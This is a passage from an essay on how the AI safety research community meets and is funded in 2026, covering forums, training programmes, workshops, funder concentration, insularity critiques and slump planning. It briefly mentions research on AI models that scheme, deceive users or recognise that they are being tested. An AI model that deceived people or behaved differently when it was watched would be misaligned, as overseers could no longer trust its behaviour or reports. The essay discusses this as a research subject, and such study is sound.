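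That design could show whether one well-placed introduction helps a whole community, which is closer to what happened when Hinton met Sejnowski. But all the communities were at one large university, where researchers already had salaries and laboratories, and none was at risk of disappearing. Histories remain the main evidence for how meetings affect a field that has lost its funding and standing, and almost all of them come from a field that recovered.

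## Where AI safety researchers meet in 2026

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, whether because people misuse them, they fail, or they pursue aims their developers did not intend. It includes technical work, such as finding out what happens inside a neural network or testing whether a model will deceive its users, and research on the laws and institutions that might govern AI.

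AI safety researchers have many more places to meet than the connectionists had in either lean period. But a large share of them depend on the same funder, and most of the offices are in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. Critics also complain that researchers who meet in these places pay too little attention to people outside them.

### Forums for unfinished work

AI safety researchers do much of their arguing in public, on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, whereas connectionists argued by post and later by mailing list. LessWrong is a general discussion site that grew out of the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded one of the first organisations to study the risks of advanced AI. Anyone can submit a post, but moderators check submissions from newcomers, and AI-written posts have given them much more to check.

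The Alignment Forum is a more selective offshoot of LessWrong. To become a member, a writer has to win "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong about alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). Doing alignment work for a living is not enough, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, an online publication about AI. An unknown student with a few good posts could therefore get in before a professor who had never posted.

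The Alignment Forum mostly vets the person once instead of vetting each post, and then relies on readers to comment and vote. This is much faster than having referees judge every paper, as conferences do, but a mistake in a trusted member's post may survive unless a reader looks for it.

Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit in Berkeley, runs both sites. In *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025), it asked for $2 million for the following year, mostly for LessWrong and related projects, and it had raised about $1.46 million by June 2026. LessWrong had around 4.2 million visitors in 2025, so even the full $2 million comes to less than 50 cents a visitor. Most visitors are not safety researchers, but a forum is still very cheap for the number of people it reaches.

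### Training programmes

MATS, the largest training programme, pairs people new to safety research with experienced mentors, many of them at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Fellows do full-time research for 10 to 12 weeks, mainly in Berkeley and London. For the winter round, MATS offered fellows $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel (MATS, 2026).

About 2,200 people applied for the summer of 2026 and about 120 received offers, or one in 18. MATS has published an unusually detailed analysis of how it chose them. A language model first removed applicants who clearly fell short. In the empirical track, for people who run experiments on AI systems, a language model then graded the rest, and MATS combined the marks:

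score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS multiplied the research mark by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the chosen projects, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant, before adding up the marks. The top 600 or so applicants could then apply to particular mentors, who ranked them.

The multiplier can rank a stronger researcher below someone with more relevant experience. Suppose an applicant with directly relevant experience gets 7 out of 10 for everything, and so scores 7.0. A physicist whose experience counts as distant gets the same technical and soft marks but 10 for research. The physicist scores 0.50 × 0.60 × 10 + 0.35 × 7 + 0.15 × 7 = 6.5, and ranks lower. The rule may well pick people who will be useful within 12 weeks, but it would have counted against the physicists who contributed a lot to connectionism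 in the early 1980s. For the winter of 2027, MATS has empirical applicants take standardised tests of research judgement and coding, which should give outsiders a better chance if the multiplier has been dropped.

Before the 2026 programmes, Ryan Kidd, answering donors' questions for MATS, estimated that each additional fellow would cost $40,800. The cost may be higher now, because the winter round's $19,200 stipend and $24,000 computing allowance together exceed that figure. In today's money, the grant for the 1993 connectionist school was worth about a fortieth as much per student, but that school was far shorter and its teachers were mostly unpaid.

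MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Kidd reported that, of alumni from before 2025, 80% were still working on AI safety and 10% had founded organisations or teams. These shares are high, but they have the same selection problem as the famous alumni of the connectionist schools, since MATS makes offers to only one applicant in 18. Some recent alumni may also still be funded by MATS, since more than 80% of fellows get an extension of six to 12 months (MATS, 2026).

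In 2025 MATS asked alumni what had helped them, and 123 replied. Better research or technical skills came first, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). The analysis's conclusion that connections and credentials mattered more than skill holds only if the last three counts are added together. MATS warns that respondents were probably the more successful and engaged alumni.

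ARENA, a five-week course in London, teaches programmers and scientists the machine-learning skills they need for safety research. The course that began in May 2026 received 571 applications. ARENA accepted 35 people, of whom eight could not come and one left early. The rest worked in pairs through exercises on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network), reinforcement learning and model testing. They estimated that learning the material from the four taught weeks alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks. One said the main benefit was the "structure and motivation" to do it at all.

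Six of the 26 people who finished the course had full-time safety jobs to go to, all secured before it began. Two others were in hiring processes that resulted directly from attending, which is better evidence that the course made a difference. Participants rated the shared office 9.4 out of 10 on average, and many said they learned most about the field over lunch and dinner. Four complained that the workspace was too crowded to concentrate in.

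AI Safety Camp is much cheaper and runs online, so participants do not have to move to London or Berkeley. Teams work for three months on projects the organisers have chosen in advance. The eleventh edition ran from January to April 2026, according to AI Safety Camp (2025), and the organisers have since been raising money for a twelfth. They had told donors that they could run 25 projects on $40,000 in donations and about $21,000 left over from earlier camps. An earlier edition had 130 people on 26 projects, or five per project. With teams of that size, the budget comes to about $490 per participant, roughly an eightieth of the cost of a MATS fellow.

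Most of the difference is that AI Safety Camp doesn't pay its participants' living costs. Stipends would have raised the budget to $300,000 for 40 projects. Three months of unpaid research mostly suits people who have another income or can work in the evenings. The camp does reach places the larger programmes may miss, such as India. ML4Good also works outside the two main hubs. In 2026 it offered free residential courses in Europe and South Africa, each for about 20 people and lasting a little over a week.

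### Invited workshops and open conferences

The closest present equivalent of the old Snowbird workshop is the Alignment Workshop, which the research organisation FAR.AI holds in a different city each time. FAR.AI reported in *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) that more than 200 people came to London on 2 and 3 March 2026 for talks and discussion. Most talks were short. Conversations were off the record unless the people concerned agreed otherwise, according to the event's page, *London Alignment Workshop*. This makes it easier for researchers at competing companies to discuss unfinished work, but outsiders hear less of it.

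Anyone can apply to the workshop by describing their background, what they hope to achieve and whom they want to meet, and the organisers choose among the applicants. A former physicist who had just entered the field described the process in *My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026). The writer held a safety fellowship in Cambridge that accepts fewer than 1% of applicants, and only about 15% of the fellows who applied to the workshop got in.

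The newcomer used an app that listed everyone attending to arrange three or four private meetings a day. The newcomer was studying whether a model trained to forget dangerous knowledge has really lost it or has only stopped showing it. Two people independently recommended the same third person, who had thought about the problem for longer and gave detailed criticism. Over coffee, another researcher suggested a possible collaboration. This is one enthusiastic account, written within weeks of the event, so it shows how such a workshop can help but not how often it does. It fits the evidence from the Gordon conferences, where junior people and those with an existing connection gained most.

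FAR.AI often holds its Alignment Workshops around the same time as larger conferences. The San Diego workshop in December 2025 took place just before NeurIPS. Nearly 200 people attended a one-day workshop in Seoul during the week of ICML, according to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). The deep learning session of 2007 similarly drew its audience from NIPS. In November 2026, FAR.AI's *Events* page listed policy conferences in Brussels and Washington for 2027 but no date for another Alignment Workshop, though it still described the series as active. FAR.AI also holds a weekly seminar in Berkeley that people elsewhere can watch online.

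Open meetings bring in a wider range of people. The International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence (IASEAI) held its 2026 conference at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris. One session covered AI governance, human rights and democratic values, according to AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris*. The Gentle Light's news summary, *AI safety in Paris raised questions about global governance*, reports more than 800 participants from 65 countries but no meaningful delegation from the United States.

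The large machine-learning conferences also have workshops on safety. The Pluralistic Alignment Workshop, held at ICML on 11 July 2026, was about how to build AI for people whose values conflict, and it had an open call for papers. Machine-learning researchers who would never apply to a standalone safety workshop can walk into one of these between other sessions. Connectionists lost that kind of contact with other researchers when NIPS was turning down their papers.

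| Venue | Main job | Latest or next round | Size | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong and the Alignment Forum | Exchanging and criticising ideas | Continuous | Millions of readers, far fewer writers | Online |
| MATS | Recruiting and training | Begins 19 January 2027 | About 120 (summer 2026) | Berkeley and London |
| ARENA | Teaching methods | May to June 2026 | 26 | London |
| AI Safety Camp | Recruiting | January to April 2026 | About 130 (ninth edition) | Online |
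| Alignment Workshop | Introductions | July 2026 | Nearly 200 | Seoul, after London |
| IASEAI conference | Open exchange across fields | 2026 | More than 800 | Paris |

### Two cities and one large funder

In London, many safety researchers share an office, the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), in Shoreditch. Its tenants include Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses. ARENA (2025) lists four other programmes for new researchers and founders in the same building. Berkeley has FAR.AI's office and Lightcone's conference campus, Lighthaven. Lighthaven has hosted more than 35 programmes and large events in a year, and covers most of its costs by renting out space.

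Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo, shows how closely these places connect. He told Kidd that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". In 2026 he gave talks to the ARENA class, in the building where Apollo has its office, and spoke at the London Alignment Workshop. A beginner at LISA can meet a possible future employer at lunch, which would be much harder for a beginner in Nairobi, even though both can read the same papers.

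Much of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Transformer, which gets most of its own funding from Coefficient, put the total at more than $205 million since January 2024 for groups working on advanced AI. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, Coefficient's technical safety team made more than $150 million of grants in 2025 alone, though the two figures may not count the same things. A single $160 million grant to a research organisation called Resolution was about as large as the team's total for that year. It is the largest AI safety grant Coefficient has ever made, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*.

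Coefficient also supports ARENA and MATS. Longterm Wiki's grant database entry, *MATS Research — General Support*, lists $23.6 million for MATS over two years from May 2025, though the database marks the entry as having failed a source check. If the amount is right, the grant comes to $11.8 million a year. MATS took roughly 200 fellows a year at the time, which at Kidd's figure of $40,800 per fellow would have cost about $8.2 million before fixed overheads, so this grant alone could have paid for most of the programme. MATS also lets fellows spend their fellowship at Coefficient as junior grant-makers, so people whose training Coefficient funded can help decide who receives its later grants.

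Lightcone is an exception. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) records $2.96 million in support over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for work other than LessWrong. Lightcone now relies mainly on private donations, so the field's main forum does not depend on the field's main funder, although it has had to look for other money every year.

Manifund, a website for funding projects, gives people in the field small budgets to pass on to projects they believe in. In August 2023 Kidd and three others gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group that Kidd counts among those founded by MATS alumni. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received the $160 million. Manifund estimates that if the grant had been an investment, it would have grown 53-fold, to $7.6 million, which is more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on all such grants.

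These people evidently spotted a promising group early, when a stranger might have missed it. But Kidd was also helping to fund a group that came out of his own programme, and Manifund measures its success by what Coefficient later paid. A second funder adds less independence than it seems to if it mainly finds projects for the first.

Public funding is smaller and tends to pay for research projects or government staff, not for forums and offices. According to Transformer, American federal agencies have limited interest in alignment research. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute announced a £15 million (about $20 million) fund for alignment research, with CIFAR among its partners. The fund was roughly an eighth the size of the Resolution grant. Governments contribute more through their staff. Of the 34 speakers whose talks FAR.AI summarised after the London workshop, five worked full-time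 for the British institute or the European Union's AI Office, and a sixth split his time between the institute and Oxford.

### The dispute over insularity

Transformer's article covers the main complaints about this network. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal who also posts on LessWrong, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in ordinary machine-learning venues. Some said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Others said they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. The first answer is worrying because in 1972 neither Anderson nor Kohonen could have named the person he most needed to meet.

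Krueger and Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, both describe distrust from academics outside AI safety. Krueger wrote that unsupported claims on LessWrong lead some established academics to conclude that its users are very confident and know very little. Saphra compared academics' suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

Other critics are researchers in natural language processing, who were studying language models long before most safety researchers. They complain that newcomers to interpretability rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with the academic literature. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe suggested in a 2024 paper that academics also had reasons to go along with the fashion, because students needed advisers and funders needed people to fund.

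The most specific charge of groupthink concerns research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. In the 1970s several researchers reported that apes had learned language, and critics later concluded that they had read too much into the animals' behaviour. A paper quoted in Transformer warns that scheming researchers could misread AI systems in the same way, because most of the studies come from a small, overlapping group of authors who already expect dangerous AI soon. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, similarly blames the popularity of one kind of interpretability on the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and the grant-makers around them.

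Defenders of the network mostly cite its speed. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and Hobbhahn told Transformer that AI changes as much in that time as other fields do in three years. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, found it much easier to choose people he knew for a new team, because strangers needed vetting first. FAR.AI founder Adam Gleave said people have usually seen the important papers online before a conference begins.

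Peer review is flawed too, because it is unpaid and some overworked referees now hand the job to a chatbot, a practice ICML has condemned. Transformer, though critical overall, grants that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum host quick, detailed, good-faith discussions that are rare in traditional venues. The network also developed when most academics considered the subject "very fringe", in Krueger's words. The connectionists met much the same reaction and turned out to be right about neural networks. That is some reason not to trust the academic consensus blindly, although academics have rejected plenty of other fringe subjects for good reason.

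The venues are also less closed than the harshest descriptions suggest. Of the 34 London speakers, 12 were affiliated with universities or academic institutes and eight with Google DeepMind. One of the 12, Christopher Summerfield of Oxford, gave a talk comparing research on scheming with the ape studies, so the organisers gave a platform to one of the sharpest criticisms of the field. The deep learning workshops likewise invited a critic, Jitendra Malik, in 2010.

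Researchers in the network can also change their minds. Google DeepMind cut back some of its work on the interpretability methods that Hendrycks had criticised. In London, its researcher Neel Nanda presented a more practical approach, testing how models behave in particular settings rather than trying to understand them completely. Teaching seems to change more slowly. One student in the ARENA class of 2026 asked whether the course should spend less time on interpretability now that the companies' priorities were shifting, but nine of the 26 students named interpretability as their favourite part.

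### What evidence could settle

To test whether safety researchers repeat known work more than others do, someone could take random samples of interpretability papers and forum posts from the safety network and from academic groups, remove the names, and ask specialists in language processing to look for earlier versions of each method. The academic sample is needed because academics also repeat one another. Backpropagation, for example, was invented several times. If 10% of the academic work and 20% of the safety work were rediscoveries, about 200 items from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

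There is a little evidence on whether the network's work can pass peer review. LASR Labs, a training programme at LISA, says that NeurIPS accepted half the papers from its spring 2025 group. NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of submissions, so this is a good result, but one group writes only a handful of papers, and programmes tend to advertise their best years. It would be more useful to know what happens to all the work that safety organisations post online, including work they never submit anywhere.

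Researchers could test whether academics' trust in a paper depends on its source by sending them the same paper, with some copies naming a university and others a safety organisation, and asking them to rate the methods. If the ratings differed, the academics would be reacting to the source. If the ratings were equally low, the safety researchers would have to improve the paper.

A similar experiment could check for bias in studies of scheming. Raters would read records of what an AI system did without knowing which experiment each one came from, and half of them would doubt that scheming is a serious risk. If believers and doubters disagreed widely about the same records, the conclusions would depend too much on the reader. If they mostly agreed, the charge of wishful interpretation would be much weaker, though researchers could still share a preference for certain questions.

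MATS could also compare applicants who just made its cut-off with those who just missed it. The connectionist summer schools were too small for this test. MATS mentors already rank their applicants, and with around 100 mentors in a round, a few rounds should provide enough people on each side.

No experiment can settle how many mistakes are worth accepting to publish three months sooner. The answer depends partly on when dangerous AI systems will arrive, and people in the field disagree about that by a decade or more. But researchers don't always have to choose between speed and peer review. They can post a result immediately, use the comments to improve it, and then submit it to a conference, where a referee from outside the Berkeley community will read it.

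## Which community infrastructure would last through a slump

AI shares have been falling for two months as of December 2026, and much of AI safety's future funding depends on them. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost 47.5% of its value between 6 October and 20 November (Bomey, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, 2026). It lost another 7.8% on 4 December (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*, 2026). AI safety is not in a slump, and there is no sign yet that safety funders are cutting their grants.

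A slump could start in at least three ways. Donors could lose wealth tied to AI shares while AI kept improving, AI progress could stall, or people could stop believing warnings about AI, whatever the state of the technology. Each would do different damage, so a venue that survives one might not survive another.

### Donors lose wealth while AI keeps improving

In May 2024 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, warned that a crash in AI shares could halve the capital of many AI safety donors, because they hold AI shares and their other investments would probably fall at the same time. *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety* (Todd, 2024) put the chance of Nvidia's shares halving within a year at about 15%, based on option prices that implied volatility of about 60% a year. If one standard deviation is 0.6 in logarithms, a halving is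 a change of −0.69, or 1.16 standard deviations. A bell curve puts 12% of outcomes below that, and the usual correction for drift raises the figure to just under 20%. Todd's estimate lies between these figures, so it was reasonable.

Todd also saw that shares could crash while AI improved, if customers were slow to pay for it. Something like that seems to be happening. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's target for the quarter.

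Most informed people think a deeper fall is a serious possibility. The economist Owen Lamont puts the chance that US shares are in an AI bubble at 70%, though he doesn't think they are absurdly overvalued and doesn't claim to know when they will peak (Lichtenberg, *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*, 2026). In Bank of America's November survey, 34% of fund managers named an AI bubble as the biggest risk, up from 23% a month earlier (Kommersant, *Bank of America*, 2026). In the same survey, 52% expected one of the big AI spenders to announce a cut in investment within six months (EconoTimes, *Fund Managers Cut Technology Overweight to 12% Amid AI Spending Concerns*, 2026).

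The highest estimate comes from economists at Cambridge and London Business School, who used language models to score 170 years of articles in *The Economist* for talk of speculation. Their method put the probability of an AI bubble in September 2026 as high as 97%, according to Wilkins (2026), *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*. But they also found that financial journalists warn of bubbles far too often, and a method trained on past bubbles can produce overconfident estimates. None of these figures measures the chance that safety funding will fall.

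A crash might not leave safety donors short of money, because the sums are now so large. Anthropic went public in November. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company's charitable fund, its employees' pledges and its matching gifts were together worth about $156 billion at $95 a share, and about $144 billion four days later at $87.64. Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants for 2025 came to a little over $150 million, about a thousandth of that pool. If Anthropic's shares fell by 70%, the pool would still hold about $43 billion, and $150 million would be about a third of 1% of it.

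Safety organisations should therefore worry at least as much about when the money arrives and where it goes as about how much there is. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and that charities fighting poverty and animal suffering also hope for some of the money. The founders may have to wait until November 2027. Their separate pledges, worth $112 billion at the offer price, are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. An organisation with six months of cash could close before its likely donors can sell or give away their shares.

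The new money wouldn't spread the risk much either. Dustin Moskovitz, who set up Coefficient with his wife Cari Tuna, was an early investor in Anthropic, and the couple moved their stake into a non-profit last year. Coefficient and many of the new donors therefore depend on Anthropic. Pollard quotes the head of an animal-welfare charity as saying that effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with their donations) have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. They learned this when Sam Bankman-Fried, one of their largest backers, turned out to be a fraud, but AI safety has not yet applied the lesson.

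### A stall in AI progress

A stall in AI progress looks much less likely than a fall in donors' wealth. Progress in late 2026 is fast, and forecasters have tended to underestimate it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a panel of experts gave a median forecast of 14% for the best 2026 score on a hard programming test, and that results published soon after suggested this was much too low.

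The same institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives 2030 as the median expert's date for AI to succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours. Superforecasters, people with a good record of prediction, said 2028. Models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. That isn't quite the same test, since "often" may mean less than 80%, but it makes 2030 look late.

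AI progress could still stall. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, which judged all of them plausible. In the slowest, progress stops after 2025, and AI can quickly do many tasks that take people hours but is unreliable and needs a lot of human help. Possible causes include diminishing returns from bigger models, a shortage of computing power and a large drop in investment. Progress plainly continued through 2026, but a market crash could still cause such a drop in investment. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) also considers slowdowns, but expects capabilities to keep rising.

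One widely repeated figure makes a stall sound more likely than it is. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the average expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected 28% of panellists to say in 2030 that progress had been slow, and 23% to say it had been rapid. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025) points out that the institute presented these shares as probabilities. An expert who was certain of moderate progress could still expect 28% of colleagues to call it slow. Even in the panel's slow scenario, AI became a good deal more capable than it was in 2025, so choosing that scenario would not mean that progress had stalled.

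A real stall in AI progress would at least give safety researchers more time. Todd makes this point to defend donors who hold AI shares. Their wealth falls when AI advances slowly, but it grows when AI advances quickly and the danger is greater.

### Warnings lose credibility

Nobody seems to have estimated how likely this is, and it would be hard to estimate because it depends on the other two. Todd expects that after a crash many people would see those who had warned about AI as alarmists who had fallen for another bubble, even if the crash was little evidence about the long-term danger. New laws would be harder to pass. Funders would cut projects, morale would drop, and quarrels would attract hostile press coverage, which would lower morale further. He wants advocates to be careful about hyping what AI will do in the short term, since hype makes the case for safety seem to rest on short-term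 predictions.

The connectionists' first lean period was closest to this kind of slump. On Haigh's account, AI research as a whole grew steadily through the 1970s, while neural-network researchers had lost the argument for their approach. Neural networks recovered when researchers could show that they worked, above all in the contests of 2011 and 2012. Safety researchers have no equivalent contest to win. A disaster would be the clearest proof that their warnings were right, although smaller failures might persuade people sooner.

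### Proposals for preparing

Some people who want the community to prepare for a slump still think planning for fast progress should come first. If AI could match people at most work by about 2030, the research needed before then can't wait, and a community that saved its money for a slump that never came would have wasted its best chance. On this view, preparations should either take few resources or be useful even without a slump. Todd likewise recommends only steps that take few resources, such as having a plan for a fall in donations.

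Donors disagree about whether they should also sell their AI shares. Greg Colbourn, replying to Todd, argued that they should, mainly because the shares give donors a financial interest in companies they may need to restrain. Todd shared the worry but thought selling would be very expensive. If AI transformed the economy, AI companies might grow from 5% of the stock market to more than half. A donor who held the whole market would then miss over 90% of the gains from AI shares, just when the money could matter most. *Does EA’s funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* argues instead that donations will be needed most if AI goes badly, which is also when AI shares may collapse.

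An organisation with staff to pay can keep a year or two of spending in government bonds without settling that argument. Two-year US bonds paid 4.8% in early December.

A small staff can run a forum, a course or a list of events for any number of people, so the cost per user falls as the field grows. Supporters of cheap platforms and hubs want at least some of the staff to be paid, because volunteers tend to leave and a list of events is only useful if it is complete. They also favour hubs in cheaper cities, where a grant lasts longer than in London or Berkeley. Governments will probably pay for model testing and well-known academics, which leaves private donors to support forums, courses outside universities and people without the usual credentials. The experiments on meetings offer some support for this approach, but they suggest that online contact spreads ideas better than it builds trust.

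Training programmes turn away many people who could do good research, and a year without new fellows would mean fewer experienced researchers later. These reasons for protecting the programmes are weaker in a slump, because there would be fewer jobs to go to. A programme that trained 100 people for ten jobs would mostly be training them for other careers. The Connectionist summer schools stopped for twelve years without ending the field, partly because professors like Hinton and Bengio kept supervising doctoral students.

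Safety researchers could copy NCAP's small, closed, regular workshops. These would suit a slump, when researchers would have time for slow projects. But they would also make the complaints about insularity worse, and a close group can stay on the wrong approach for years, as NCAP did with unlabelled data. A safety version would need some members who disagreed with the rest.

Publishing at established academic conferences would bring safety researchers outside referees, students from other fields and a better chance of a university job, and somebody else would pay for the meetings. This should work well if donors lost money but people still thought the subject important. It would work badly if the field lost credibility, because sceptical referees could reject safety papers, as NIPS referees did with papers on neural networks. Researchers would also have to start before a slump, because a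 reputation takes years to build.

**Political organising.** Another camp wants to use a crash to restrict AI companies. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, a 2025 essay, proposes funding experienced organisers from outside AI safety. It argues that a crash would weaken the companies and turn journalists against them, but that safety researchers would be poorly placed to respond because they have spent years advising from inside and would be ridiculed for having talked about powerful AI. Organisers could bring together people who are already angry about AI, including artists, privacy campaigners, families targeted by deepfakes and some Christian groups, and use civil disobedience if necessary.

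Readers objected that the essay did not explain what the organisers would do. One reader thought that a failing company would find a buyer and that people would go on using AI, and later put the chance of a cascading crash at 25%. The premise that the companies are short of money is also weaker now. The essay said that OpenAI and Anthropic were each losing more than $5 billion a year, but Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in a share sale in November 2026. The plan might still be good politics, and organisers could do useful work whether or not there was a crash, but it would not keep research going or help a researcher who had lost a grant.

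### What a 70% cut would leave

A rough budget shows how differently these things are priced. Suppose that a community runs five of them for a year:

| Item | Yearly cost | Where the price comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting of 30 people for five days | $60,000 | Assumes $1,000 each for travel and $1,000 for hotel, meals and rooms |
| Two-week school for 65 students and 20 teachers | $144,000 | Room and board at the 1993 price in today's money ($690), plus an assumed $1,000 each for travel |
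| Moderated forum | $2,000,000 | What Lightcone asked donors for |
| Fellowship for 120 people for three months | $4,896,000 | $40,800 per fellow, the MATS estimate |
| Office with 50 desks | $600,000 | Assumes $1,000 per desk per month |
| **Total** | **$7,700,000** | |

The school's cost estimate assumes unpaid teachers and rooms lent by a university, as in 1993. Lightcone's $2 million also covers some projects besides LessWrong. The fellowship's cost estimate is probably too low for the next MATS round.

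The meeting and the school together cost less than 3% of the total, while the fellowship accounts for nearly two-thirds. Cancelling both the meeting and the school would save $204,000, enough for five fellows. A funder who cuts the small items first will therefore lose two venues and save little.

If income falls by 70%, the community has $2.31 million left. The simplest response is to cut everything by the same proportion. That would leave a meeting of nine people, a school for about 19 students, 36 fellows, 15 desks and $600,000 for the forum, which would probably stay online but lose most of its moderators.

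The table compares this with three other choices. The ratings are judgements based on each kind of venue's past record, and someone with a higher opinion of forums or a lower opinion of schools would change several.

| Choice | What it keeps | Introductions | Methods | Recruiting | Judging quality | Morale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut everything equally | A little of each | Fair | Fair | Fair | Weak | Fair |
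| Forum, meeting and school first | All three in full, with $106,000 left over | Good | Fair | Fair | Good | Good |
| Fellowship first | 56 fellows | Fair | Good | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Office, then fellowship | 50 desks and 41 fellows | Fair | Good | Good | Weak | Good, for those in the office |

Keeping the forum, the meeting and the school preserves the most functions. The money left over would pay for an online research course for about 125 people, with the same $61,000 budget as AI Safety Camp. The main loss is intensive training, because two weeks at a school cannot replace three months with a mentor. A field that already had enough trained people could accept that loss for a few years. If the slump lasted ten years, recruitment would become the bigger problem, unless universities did the recruiting.

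This result depends heavily on the price of the forum. If a bare version could run on $1 million, the community could keep the forum, the meeting and the school, and still pay for 27 fellows. The forum may also be safer than the budget implies, because Lightcone relies mainly on private donors rather than Coefficient. But those donors may own AI shares too.

An office that rents out space for events can cover much of its own cost, as Lighthaven does in Berkeley. Many of its customers are safety organisations, though, so its income would probably fall when theirs did. A long lease would then be the hardest cost on the list to cut, whereas the organisers of a meeting can skip a year.

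Funders could also pay for the small items in advance. If money earns 5% a year, which was roughly the yield on ten-year US government bonds in early December, the sum needed to pay for the meeting for ten years is

$60,000 × (1 − 1.05⁻¹⁰) / 0.05 ≈ $463,000

ignoring inflation. That is less than the price of 12 fellowships, and it would give the group the same ten-year horizon that NCAP had, whatever happened to Anthropic's shares.

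### Who pays the researchers

The meeting is cheap only because somebody else pays the salaries of the 30 people who attend. Most of the connectionists of the 1970s and 1990s had a university salary, or at least a research post in psychology, engineering or neuroscience. Their departments might think little of neural networks, but a professor who could teach statistics or cognitive psychology still had a job, whether or not the workshops continued.

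Many safety researchers have no such job. They live on fellowships and short grants, and if the grants stop they have to find other work. MATS's stipend of $6,400 a month comes to $76,800 a year, or $78,800 with $2,000 added for a place at the meeting. At that rate, the whole reduced budget of $2.31 million would support 29 people if it funded no forum, school or office. That is more than the dozen or so connectionists Olazaran listed, but only about a quarter of one MATS cohort.

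The comparison therefore works best for safety researchers who already have permanent university posts. They could carry on much as Anderson or Grossberg did, and a small yearly meeting would probably help them a lot. The comparison works less well for company researchers, who earn more but whose employers can move them to other projects, as LeCun found at AT&T. People on short grants would need a salary more than they would need meetings. If donors want their money to keep helping after a crash, funding university posts while AI shares are still valuable might do more than funding any of the five venues in the budget.

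Safety researchers may also have a deadline. Neural networks did not win over computer vision researchers until 2012, but the delay put nobody in danger, so the connectionists could wait until computers were fast enough. If donors lost their wealth while AI kept improving, safety research that survived for 20 years before succeeding might come too late. This is the best reason to spend part of a reduced budget on people who can work on current problems, even if a forum and a yearly meeting would keep the community together for longer.

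### Access to large models

Modest computers were enough to keep connectionism going, though not to prove it right. Much safety research needs large models, because researchers want to know how those models behave. In the winter MATS round, each fellow's computing allowance is larger than the stipend. Researchers also need access to the models. They can download some capable ones and examine or retrain them, but companies keep the weights of their most advanced models private. Outsiders can usually send those models questions and read the answers, but cannot see what happens inside.

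Theoretical research comes closest to the old conditions. Mathematical work on how an AI system should reason about itself or other agents, for example, mainly requires time and a few colleagues who can find the mistakes. Research on laws and institutions is similar, as are experiments on small networks that one person can train on a single machine, although a result from a small network may not hold for a large one. Interpretability research and behaviour tests on downloadable models are in the middle. Testing the newest models for deception and changing how companies train them would suffer most, because outsiders can't do either without the companies' help.

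This would push a poorer field towards theory and small models, whether or not those were the most useful subjects. The connectionists had the same constraint, but they were lucky that the methods they tried on tiny problems later worked on huge ones. Safety researchers can't count on that. For example, a large model may be able to recognise that it is being tested, and researchers can learn little about what it would do by studying a small model that can't.

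Cheaper AI tools would narrow the gap in computing. One reader of the 2025 crash essay pointed out that companies can quickly cut their spending on training but can't undo the data centres they have already built, so a crash would leave a surplus of computing power and push prices down. The author agreed and expected cheap computing to last for at least three years, about the life of the chips. If the price of computing fell by 90%, the combined stipend and computing allowance for a MATS fellow would halve from $43,200 to $21,600, and almost all of the remainder would be the stipend.

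But cheap computing would be available to everyone. The author worried that researchers freed from the pressure to release products would use it to invent more efficient kinds of AI. And a loss of credibility might not make computing cheaper, since AI companies could be doing very well and buying all the chips they can get.

AI tools can also do some of what a community used to do. Anderson and Kohonen each missed earlier papers that the other knew about, and a modern AI system searching for related work would probably have found them. It can also write much of the code for an experiment, which would have saved LeCun and Bottou some of the six months they spent on their simulator. A lone researcher in 2026 is therefore much better off for methods and literature than one in 1972. AI tools are less likely to help someone get hired, the way Fahlman helped Hinton.

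Cheaper tools would not close the gap in access to the most advanced models. Researchers who depend on that access need an agreement with a company or a government institute, and they will probably get better terms while the companies are still keen to show that they take safety seriously.
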